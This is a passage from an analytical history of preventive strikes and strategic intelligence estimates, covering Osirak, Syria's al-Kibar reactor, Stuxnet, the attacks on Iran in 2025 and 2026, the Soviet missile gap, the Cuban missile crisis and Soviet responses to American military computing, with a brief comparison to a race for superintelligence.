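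Begin put the case for an air strike to his security cabinet on 14 October 1980. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a raid would succeed. They also expected serious political harm. Begin overrode them. He wanted to attack before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards might release radiation. His deadline was therefore the reactor's start-up, years before Iraq could have had a weapon.

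On 7 June 1981, eight F-16s dropped 16 bombs and destroyed the reactor in under two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died.

### How dangerous the reactor was

Outside experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Even the most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kg, so the times below are the minimum Iraq would have needed to collect enough for one bomb.

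| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Researchers for the US Congress were even more doubtful. They thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

Israel's figure had some technical basis. The CIA calculated that Iraq could raise the reactor's output to 10 kg a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but strongly doubted that it could do this without the IAEA or the French noticing. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether Iraq could evade detection.

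Reiter thinks Iraq could not have cheated for long. French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have required extra fuel from France, the only supplier, which could have withheld it. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who expected inspections to fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months in 1980, claiming that an Iranian air raid had left the site unsafe. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

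Begin's government seems to have misjudged the danger in much the same way as American planners misjudged Baotou in 1963.

### Whether the raid stopped Iraq

Most governments condemned the raid at first, but many Western officials later saw it as a success. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years.

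Braut-Hegghammer (2011), *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to reach a different conclusion. She found that the raid forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, says Iraq had wanted Osirak mainly so that its scientists could learn what they needed to run a better reactor later, free of inspection.

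Iraq greatly expanded its nuclear programme after the raid, by Reiter's account from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back to work his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter the Israelis. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants. On Jafar's advice Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was a ruin while the real work went on elsewhere.

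Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best one. Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult to make, and he takes Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 as proof that the raid worked. Reiter replies that Tamsett overestimates how much plutonium Osirak could have produced and underestimates Iraq's progress with uranium. Tamsett's figure of 25 kg of plutonium a year is three times even Israel's estimate. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and planned to build 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

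Reiter adds that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of bomb design that they would have faced with either material, such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core. If he is right, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 whether or not Israel had attacked, so we can't judge from its lack of one whether the raid worked.

Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict fits the evidence best. Saddam had been telling aides since 1978 that he needed a bomb, so the raid did not give him the idea, but it probably turned a badly organised effort into a serious one. It is unclear how much of the programme's growth the raid caused, because Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and had other reasons to want the weapon. Some of the testimony may also be unreliable, because several witnesses were scientists defending their own records, and former colleagues accuse one of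 them, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating or worse.

Supporters of force can still point out that it took a war to stop Saddam. Navon (2025) argues in *Diplomacy Has Never Prevented Nuclear Proliferation* that only force or the threat of it has ever stopped states from going nuclear. But American bombers in 1991 missed some plants because nobody in Washington knew they existed. After its defeat, Iraq had to admit international inspectors, who found and dismantled what was left of the programme.

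### The Syrian reactor

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush was confident the air force could destroy it, but he refused because he thought bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback".

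American intelligence officials later said they were sure the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. Olmert did not wait for better evidence, and Israeli aircraft wrecked the reactor that September, before it started up. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and few leaders condemned the attack.

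Syria is the clearest success among these cases, since it is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. Ramberg attributes this to the country's lack of scientists who could have replaced what North Korea had supplied. He was more cautious in HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*, writing that the strike might not have destroyed every vital part of the project. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, so we can't know whether it would have tried again.

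### Stuxnet

Sabotage could slow Iran's programme without an air raid. In 2010 computer security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that attacked the industrial controllers running the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. Researchers and journalists generally attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Neither government has acknowledged responsibility, so neither has officially explained what it feared or how close it thought Iran was to a nuclear weapon.

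David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Stuxnet might have broken about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran could make its own centrifuges, so it replaced the broken ones and went on enriching. Ramberg estimates that such cyberattacks cause delays of only months. He thinks the 1979 explosions in France would have delayed Osirak by years if they had destroyed the reactor core, which Iraq could not have made itself.

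### Iran in June 2025

By June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Bombs usually need about 90 per cent, and by the agency's measure this stock would have been enough for ten weapons if Iran had enriched it further. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had begun taking steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within months. In March, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told the Senate that American intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building one. The disagreement was about what Iran had decided to do with the stockpile, not about its size.

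Inspectors were in Iran almost every day at the time. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day. According to JISS, an Israeli think tank, the United States joined the twelve-day campaign later with Operation Midnight Hammer, dropping 30,000-pound "bunker buster" bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. It also fired missiles at Isfahan.

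The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years. Any estimate depends on what happened to the enriched uranium. The IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was intact, as Reuters reported in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). Diplomats said much of it had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that appeared to have survived.

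After the attack, Iran stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. By November 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the nuclear material there and could no longer tell where the uranium was or what Iran had done with it. The attackers had destroyed much of Iran's equipment but lost the best source of information about what remained.

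### The war of 2026

US and Iranian negotiators met on 26 February 2026 but did not reach a breakthrough. The United States wanted Iran to give up the stockpile. On 27 February the IAEA reported that satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day. President Trump has repeatedly said that the aim was to stop Iran from making a nuclear weapon, according to *IAEA concerned about an enrichment plant of unknown location in Isfahan*, in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). The previous campaign had ended only eight months earlier. It may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but it had not removed the fear of an Iranian weapon that led to it.

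The new war hit nuclear sites again, but nobody outside Iran has measured the damage. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) that the IAEA had been able to visit only the Bushehr power station by mid-November 2026. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to other uses. A day earlier, Trump had said that the United States did not need an agreement with Iran to end the war. No talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work had begun since the war started.

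In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state that has barely started, such as Syria, may find it too expensive to begin again, while one that already knows how to make bomb material, such as Iran, can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. She warned that attacking Iran could speed up its path to a bomb. There was no public evidence by November 2026 that Iran had built one, but without inspections this is less reassuring than it would have been before June 2025.

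### When states attack nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study of such attacks. It covers all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests conflicted. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

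The sample of attacks on nuclear programmes is small. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. Fuhrmann's later survey, which runs past 2000, covers more than a dozen attacks, all on the programmes of four countries: Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Most of these attacks happened in wars that had already started. In 1943, for example, Allied bombers hit a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German programme, and set production back by a few months. Fuhrmann also describes serious plans to attack programmes in six other countries, namely Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, China and North Korea.

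With so few cases, even the study's strongest findings are imprecise. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of about 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict very probably makes an attack more likely, but the effect could be modest or very large. The rerun confirmed the arithmetic but did not test whether the result holds under different assumptions.

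In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war. They were wrong about the attack, but their theory may have held up better, because Iran and Israel fired missiles directly at each other in 2024 and so had a history of violent conflict before the attack in June 2025. They were right to warn that Iran might have plants the attackers could not find, and that it could rebuild without foreign help.

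The finding that retaliation and condemnation don't deter attacks is harder to accept. Bush refused Olmert's request because of the expected political reaction. India called off a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, in part because officials feared international condemnation. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants, and Defense Secretary William Perry later said it had been prepared to risk war. It settled for a diplomatic agreement, partly because it feared the military consequences of an attack. General Gary Luck feared that North Korea would respond by invading South Korea, saying, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." Leaders may exaggerate their scruples afterwards, but Luck's concern was practical.

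### Targets with nuclear weapons

Fuhrmann finds several plans to attack the nuclear sites of states that already had the bomb, but hardly any attempts. Some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, but neither attack took place. After the Osirak raid, Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union wanted to help. The exception is Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a long way. American aircraft were already bombing Iraq by then, so Saddam had less to lose than a leader whose country was at peace.

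This record suggests that a target's nuclear weapons make an attack much less likely, as the model in the first section would predict. But the record could also reflect a weaker motive to attack. Israel attacked Iraq and Iran to stop them from getting the bomb, and once a state has the bomb, it is too late for that. The nuclear cases can't show whether this matters more than the greater risk of retaliation, because the two nearly always occur together.

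In a contest over AI, a state might have a nuclear deterrent before it has the capability its rival fears. If one nuclear-armed state came close to building superintelligence, its nuclear-armed rival would still have reason to try to stop it.

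## Soviet long-range missiles: Sputnik, the missile gap and Cuba

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons, seemed about to gain a much faster way of delivering them. American intelligence expected the Soviets to have well over a hundred long-range missiles ready to fire by the middle of 1961, but they had four. The United States built missiles of its own and did not attack, but in October 1962 it came close to war over a few dozen Soviet missiles in Cuba.

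### What the missile added to the bomb

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. A 1950s bomber took many hours, and fighters might shoot it down on the way. No defence existed against a missile in flight, and Ronald Reagan was still hoping to build such a defence in 1983.

Soviet bombers could already threaten American cities, but missiles created a new danger because they could destroy American bombers on the ground. In 1954 the RAND analysts Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned that every defence then planned for Strategic Air Command's bombers would be useless against a weapon that arrived with essentially no warning. *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower* counted only about 40 targets that the Soviets would have to hit to knock out the American bomber bases, missile bases and main air defences, rising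 to about 140 as the United States built more of them. If a few well-aimed salvos could disarm the United States, each side would have a strong reason to strike first, and Powell expects negotiations to fail under that condition.

### Sputnik and the Gaither report

The Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The public had only the announcement as evidence of the missile test, but anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik pass overhead. Sputnik caused such shock that commentators still use the term "Sputnik moment" for a rival's surprising success, such as the release of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek.

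A special intelligence estimate that December said the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme. A month earlier, President Eisenhower had received the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), known as the Gaither report after the panel's chairman. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report, it began as a study of fallout shelters and drew on more than ninety specialists, but the panel came to worry more about the bombers. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, later asked whether the panel was right that a surprise missile attack could cripple the American retaliatory force as early as 1959 or 1960, according to a record of the discussion in the nuclear archive of the human-rights group ICAAD. A joint committee of the U.S. Congress complained in the 1970s that the report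 had "invented the first missile gap".

Eisenhower was calmer than his advisers. U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had helped show that an earlier scare about a Soviet lead in bombers was unfounded. But the flights were secret, so he could not tell the public why he was calm.

### The forecasts and the launchers

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history written in the early 1970s and since declassified, is the fullest account of the estimates. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence. It had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by then, but there had been 25. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

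In February 1960 the agencies approved a national estimate that used this work. The table compares that estimate with the one from September 1961, which drew on much better intelligence, and with the number of launchers the Soviets had, as analysts later established.

| Date | Agreed estimate, February 1960 | Air force dissent, February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
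| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The missile gap was already a political issue by the time of the February 1960 estimate. In 1959, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for every American one. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. This looked to Senator Lyndon Johnson like changing the method to get a better answer, and he and his colleagues questioned the CIA director, Allen Dulles, about it for an afternoon. John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap that autumn and won the presidency.

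The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, but in August a Corona spy satellite returned film to earth for the first time. By the summer of 1961 US intelligence agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They could also recognise missile bases, because these resembled the launch sites at the Soviet test ranges. Their estimates of the number of Soviet launchers fell quickly. On 6 September, according to the State Department's records, the agencies' opinions still ranged from "a few" to 125. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate of 21 September, put the number at 10 to 25.

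That estimate's forecast was also much more accurate. Its range for mid-1963 included the true figure, while the forecast made in 1960 had been about four times too high.

### Why the estimates were wrong

In February 1960 American analysts had not identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites, so they had to infer the size of the force from test flights, guesses about factories and what the Soviets said. The low end of the 1960 forecast was based on the assumption that one plant was making missiles, and the high end on the assumption that two were.

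Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union was so closed that it was difficult to check anything he said. In February 1959 he announced that the country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts studied his statements, and a June 1959 paper accepted the claim as fact.

The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, so analysts assumed that they meant to deploy it in large numbers. This assumption was reasonable, but it was the mistake that mattered most. The rocket was too cumbersome to deploy widely. According to the 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and to press on with a smaller, second-generation missile. Even good photographs of every factory might not have revealed that decision.

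The armed services also had a stake in the answer. The air force owned the bombers and most of the long-range missiles, and a large Soviet force would help it get more of both. The army and navy competed with it for money. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts that the services and the CIA had made the year before. For mid-1961 the air force predicted 200 missiles on launchers, the CIA 150, and the army and navy 50. For mid-1963 the figures were 700, 400 and 200. The ranking fits their interests, but interests explain only part of the error. Even the army and navy, which had reason to prefer a low figure, predicted more than ten times the real number for 1961.

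The services also disagreed about what the Soviets wanted. The chief of air force intelligence, General James Walsh, believed they were seeking decisive military superiority. Most of the other agencies thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and to strike first if war seemed imminent. Since nobody could count the missiles, an analyst's opinion of Soviet intentions could determine how many he thought there were.

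The air force kept its view after the photographs arrived. Its intelligence chief dissented from the September 1961 estimate and said there were about 50 launchers. On 20 September the head of Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, told Kennedy that usable photographs covered only 10 per cent of the Soviet Union and showed 20 launch pads, so there might be many times more elsewhere. But analysts had concentrated on the places where they most expected missiles, so the rest of the country could not be assumed to have launch pads at the same rate. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, disputed Power's figures.

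### What Washington did

The United States responded to the Soviet missiles mainly by racing to build its own. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that after Sputnik the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. They included the land-based Atlas, Titan and Minuteman missiles and the Polaris missile, which submarines could keep out of reach of a surprise attack. Because the first American ICBMs would not be ready for some time, Washington also arranged to put shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

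Protecting the bombers was more urgent. The air force spread them over more bases and kept some ready to take off at short notice. From August 1961 about half were on 15-minute ground alert, which would get them into the air before Soviet missiles arrived if new radars in the far north gave warning. A 1959 briefing paper, *Vulnerability of SAC Bombers in Early 1960*, had priced shelters for a third of the B-52s at $700 million. It noted that the shelters would make the aircraft much safer but would leave problems with runways and radiation. It also considered keeping some bombers permanently in the air.

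Congress paid for science as well as weapons. In 1958 it created the space agency NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Eisenhower rejected the Gaither panel's most expensive idea, a national system of fallout shelters.

The missile programmes continued after the fear that started them had gone. In a draft memorandum of 23 September 1961, two days after the new estimate, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended buying another 100 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 50 mobile ones and six Polaris submarines in the next budget (State Department, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*). The services wanted to spend about $10 billion more over five years than he did.

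McNamara refused to seek what he called a "full first strike capability", a force able to destroy so many Soviet weapons that the rest could not severely damage the United States. He thought such a force was almost certainly impossible to achieve, since the Soviets could hide missiles in submarines and silos at fairly low cost. He also thought the Soviets would probably find it intolerable, which risked an arms race.

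Preventive war had less support than before the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, although many officials expected a large shift in power. One reason was that the United States could build missiles too, and its bombers gave it a large advantage in the meantime. An attack would also have been hard to carry out, because American analysts had not positively identified any Soviet ICBM bases until 1961. The satellites then found the launch sites and showed that there were few of them, which made an attack more practical but also less necessary.

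### The first-strike study of 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to settle the status of West Berlin, an enclave they held inside communist East Germany. Kennedy's advisers began planning for fighting on the roads to the city. If Soviet troops defeated a small Western force there, the next step was to carry out SIOP-62, the American nuclear war plan.

In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961), a Harvard economist on the White House staff, wrote that under the US nuclear war plan, the aircraft and missiles on alert would kill an expected 37 per cent of the Soviet population, and the full force 54 per cent. The plan also included targets in China and Eastern Europe. The attack would be so large that the Soviets would see it coming and fire back. Kaysen asked whether Kennedy would really order it after losing a three-division battle in Germany.

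Kaysen sketched a much smaller attack as an alternative. The United States would have to hit 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and 16 aiming points at ICBM sites to remove most of the direct threat to itself. Strikes on the staging bases could come an hour later, which left 62 targets for the first wave. Kaysen assumed that 42 of these were close enough together for 21 bombers to hit two each. Another 20 bombers would hit the rest, for a total of 41. To allow for losses on the way, 55 would set out, flying low and far apart to avoid radar. The first and last bombs would fall within 15 minutes of each other. He estimated that Soviet deaths from the first raid might be below a million, perhaps not much more than 500,000, and hoped that sparing Soviet cities would give Moscow a reason to spare American ones.

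The study depended on the new intelligence. Kaysen assumed at most eight ICBM sites, and he could not have written such a plan for the 140 to 200 launchers in the earlier forecast. But he admitted that the outcome was very uncertain. If even a few Soviet megatons reached American cities, 5 to 13 million people might die, because so many lived in New York and Chicago. He proposed a nuclear first strike in a war that had already started, not a surprise attack in peacetime or a preventive attack to stop the Soviets from building more missiles.

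*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* passed on Kennedy's questions for General Power, with a note that the existing plan allowed no surprise strike on military targets alone. When Kennedy and Power met, Power said that the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and in the coming year, and that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. The record contains no reply from Kennedy, except that he wanted to know how long the Soviets needed to launch their missiles. Lemnitzer later told him it would take five to ten minutes if the crews were fully ready and up to three hours if they were not.

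Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62, and nothing came of Kaysen's idea. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, concludes that officials considered a limited first strike only briefly and that Kennedy was more interested in avoiding nuclear war. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986), Kaysen said that he and his colleague had never urged the government to adopt the plan.

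The National Security Archive's *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked* (2014) describes a briefing on 20 July 1961 about the results of a nuclear war, given by a group whose studies sometimes had the United States launching first. Kennedy reportedly said afterwards, "And we call ourselves the human race." The American Prospect (1994) took a record of the meeting as evidence that the military was planning a first strike for 1963. Military staffs routinely study wars that their governments don't intend to start, so the record is weak evidence of a decision to launch one.

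The crisis eased when Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Four days later McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that Kennedy had approved. Gilpatric hinted that Washington knew how few ICBMs the Soviets had, and said that any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction". He meant to discourage Soviet pressure on Berlin, but he also let Khrushchev know that the Soviet bluff had failed.

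### Missiles in Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles secretly to Cuba. He planned 24 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Washington, and 16 for longer-range ones, which could reach most of the United States. Historians think he had several motives, chiefly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to make up cheaply for his shortage of ICBMs.

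Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts much of the blame on Washington. He argues that American superiority and the Jupiter missiles in Turkey led Moscow to suspect that the United States was considering a first strike, and that this suspicion was justified because the Kennedy administration had "strongly considered" one during the Berlin crisis. The documents support a weaker claim. Soviet leaders could not read Kennedy's files, but they could see the missiles in Turkey and had heard Gilpatric's speech. Some Americans had foreseen the problem. Senator Claiborne Pell compared the Jupiters to hypothetical Soviet missiles in Cuba in a memorandum that reached Kennedy in May 1961.

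A U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. He and his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney of Tactical Air Command described a plan for hundreds of sorties on the first day. According to McNamara's notes of the meeting, recounted by the National Security Archive (2024), Sweeney conceded that he could not guarantee to destroy all the missiles. The New York Review of Books adds that an incomplete strike might provoke the surviving crews to fire, or bring a Soviet response in Berlin. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave both sides time to reconsider, and announced it on television on 22 October.

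The Americans knew much less than they thought about the forces an invasion of Cuba would face. About 42,000 Soviet troops were on the island, several times the American estimate, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington learned about only decades later. Missing these weapons, like misidentifying the plant at Baotou, was a serious error in the intelligence that planners would have used for an attack.

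### Why Cuba and not the Soviet Union

The missiles in Cuba affected the military balance. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the 40 launchers planned for Cuba would have roughly doubled the number that could reach the United States. The missiles would also have arrived faster than ICBMs and from the south, while the American warning radars faced north. A bomber on 15-minute alert might not have got off the ground. The Joint Chiefs therefore thought the change was important.

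McNamara did not, and later events support him. By 1 October 1963, according to an estimate in the State Department's records, the Soviets had 105 to 120 ICBM launchers in operation at home. They had added more launchers in about fifteen months than they had planned to put in Cuba, but the United States did not threaten war. It also accepted the short warning time a few years later, when Soviet submarines with nuclear missiles began regular patrols off its coasts.

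The speed of the change also cannot explain the crisis on its own. In early 1960 American intelligence expected the Soviets to add at least 130 ICBM launchers in eighteen months, a much bigger shift than the one in Cuba, but officials responded by buying missiles. Secrecy mattered more. Soviet officials had assured Kennedy that they were sending no offensive weapons to Cuba. In his speech, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* (2002) puts it, he called them "nuclear cheats and liars". The United States had put its missiles in Turkey openly, under an agreement with an ally. If Khrushchev had done the same in Cuba, Kennedy would have found it harder to win foreign support for a blockade.

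The deception was especially damaging because Kennedy had publicly committed himself. In September, under attack from Republicans before the congressional elections, he had warned that the United States would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba. He probably thought he was forbidding something the Soviets had no intention of doing. On the first day of the crisis he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care, but that after his warning, doing nothing would increase the risks. He also remarked that it made little difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away. These comments are better evidence of his views than his speeches because he made them in private, though he knew he was recording the meeting.

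But concern for Kennedy's credibility could produce a crisis only because he could still act against the missiles. They were on an island near American bases, some were not yet ready, and more were coming on ships that the US Navy could stop without firing on Soviet territory. To stop the ICBMs in the Soviet Union, Kennedy would have had to start a nuclear war. His public warning is the best explanation of why he thought he had to act in Cuba. The military balance gave his generals a reason to press for an air strike, but on its own it had not been enough to make either Eisenhower or Kennedy attack.

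The settlement fits this view. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public US promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also promised to remove the Jupiters from Turkey, on condition that the Soviets kept it secret. He was willing to give up the Jupiters, which were obsolete, but didn't want to be seen trading them under pressure.

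## Computers in war: how Moscow and Beijing answered American military computing

Computers spread through the American armed forces between the 1950s, when they were used in air-defence networks, and the Gulf War of 1991. Soviet officers, and later Chinese ones, came to think that computers were changing war as much as tanks or nuclear weapons had. Both countries copied, stole, bought and reorganised in response. There is no known evidence that either country planned an attack to stop American computing.

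### From air defence to Assault Breaker

The first large military computer network was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which the US Air Force built to stop Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to very large IBM computers, which combined them into one picture of the sky and directed fighters towards intruders. The first centre opened in June 1958. By then the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile that SAGE could not stop, so the network did little to weaken the Soviet deterrent.

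The new electronics reached the battlefield in the Vietnam War. American aircraft scattered sensors along the supply routes through Laos, and IBM computers at a base in Thailand processed the signals to find targets for bombers. Guided bombs made a stronger impression. American aircraft had attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam hundreds of times before laser-guided bombs brought it down in May 1972.

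The 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours frightened American planners, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*. Egyptian infantry used cheap guided missiles to blunt Israeli tank attacks, and the two sides lost more armour and artillery than the US Army had in Europe. The Soviet Union planned to attack NATO in successive waves, or echelons, with later waves advancing through any gap the first had made. A NATO battalion at the front might face 120 tanks within half an hour. If NATO could not stop the later waves, it might have to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

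Assault Breaker, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 1978, was meant to stop them with conventional weapons. An aircraft's radar would pick out moving vehicles far behind the front, and computers would turn the radar tracks into coordinates for a missile. Over the target, the missile would release small guided munitions that homed in on individual tanks. War on the Rocks dates a successful demonstration to late 1981, against tanks 90 miles away. The US Army adopted a doctrine of deep attack in 1982 and NATO a similar one in 1984, but nobody used the main elements of Assault Breaker in combat until 1991.

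### What Soviet planners saw

Soviet theorists had begun writing about these technologies in the mid-1970s, before NATO settled on its new doctrines. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a study of their ideas, says they divided the century's wars into periods. They believed that engines and aircraft had brought one revolution, that nuclear missiles had brought another, and that microelectronics, sensors and guided weapons were now starting a third. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, promoted officers who wrote about it.

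The Soviets learned much about American plans from Western exercises and publications. In 1978, Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise. In the early 1980s, the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers thought the new conventional weapons were a more ominous change than nuclear weapons had been.

The Soviets called the combination of sensors, automated command and guided missiles a "reconnaissance-strike complex". They reasoned that tanks and missile launchers would not stay still for long, so a target's location had to pass quickly from the sensor that found it to the weapon that would destroy it. A tactical nuclear warhead can wreck a column of tanks even if it lands some way off, but accurate conventional munitions might do the same job. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts, 2011) quotes Ogarkov's 1984 claim that the new technologies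 could make conventional weapons more destructive "by at least an order of magnitude", bringing them closer in effectiveness to weapons of mass destruction. Another Soviet marshal, Viktor Kulikov, compared them more narrowly to tactical nuclear weapons. The comparison makes most sense for battlefield targets, since no guided munition of the time could destroy a city.

Soviet planners probably overestimated what the Americans could do. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* cites American specialists who said the planners gave the US military far more credit for the Assault Breaker tests than it deserved. Soviet dictionaries listed "reconnaissance-strike complex" as a foreign term, while American experts on the Soviet Union thought the idea was purely Soviet. The Americans had developed most of the parts, but the Soviets had thought harder about the effects of combining them.

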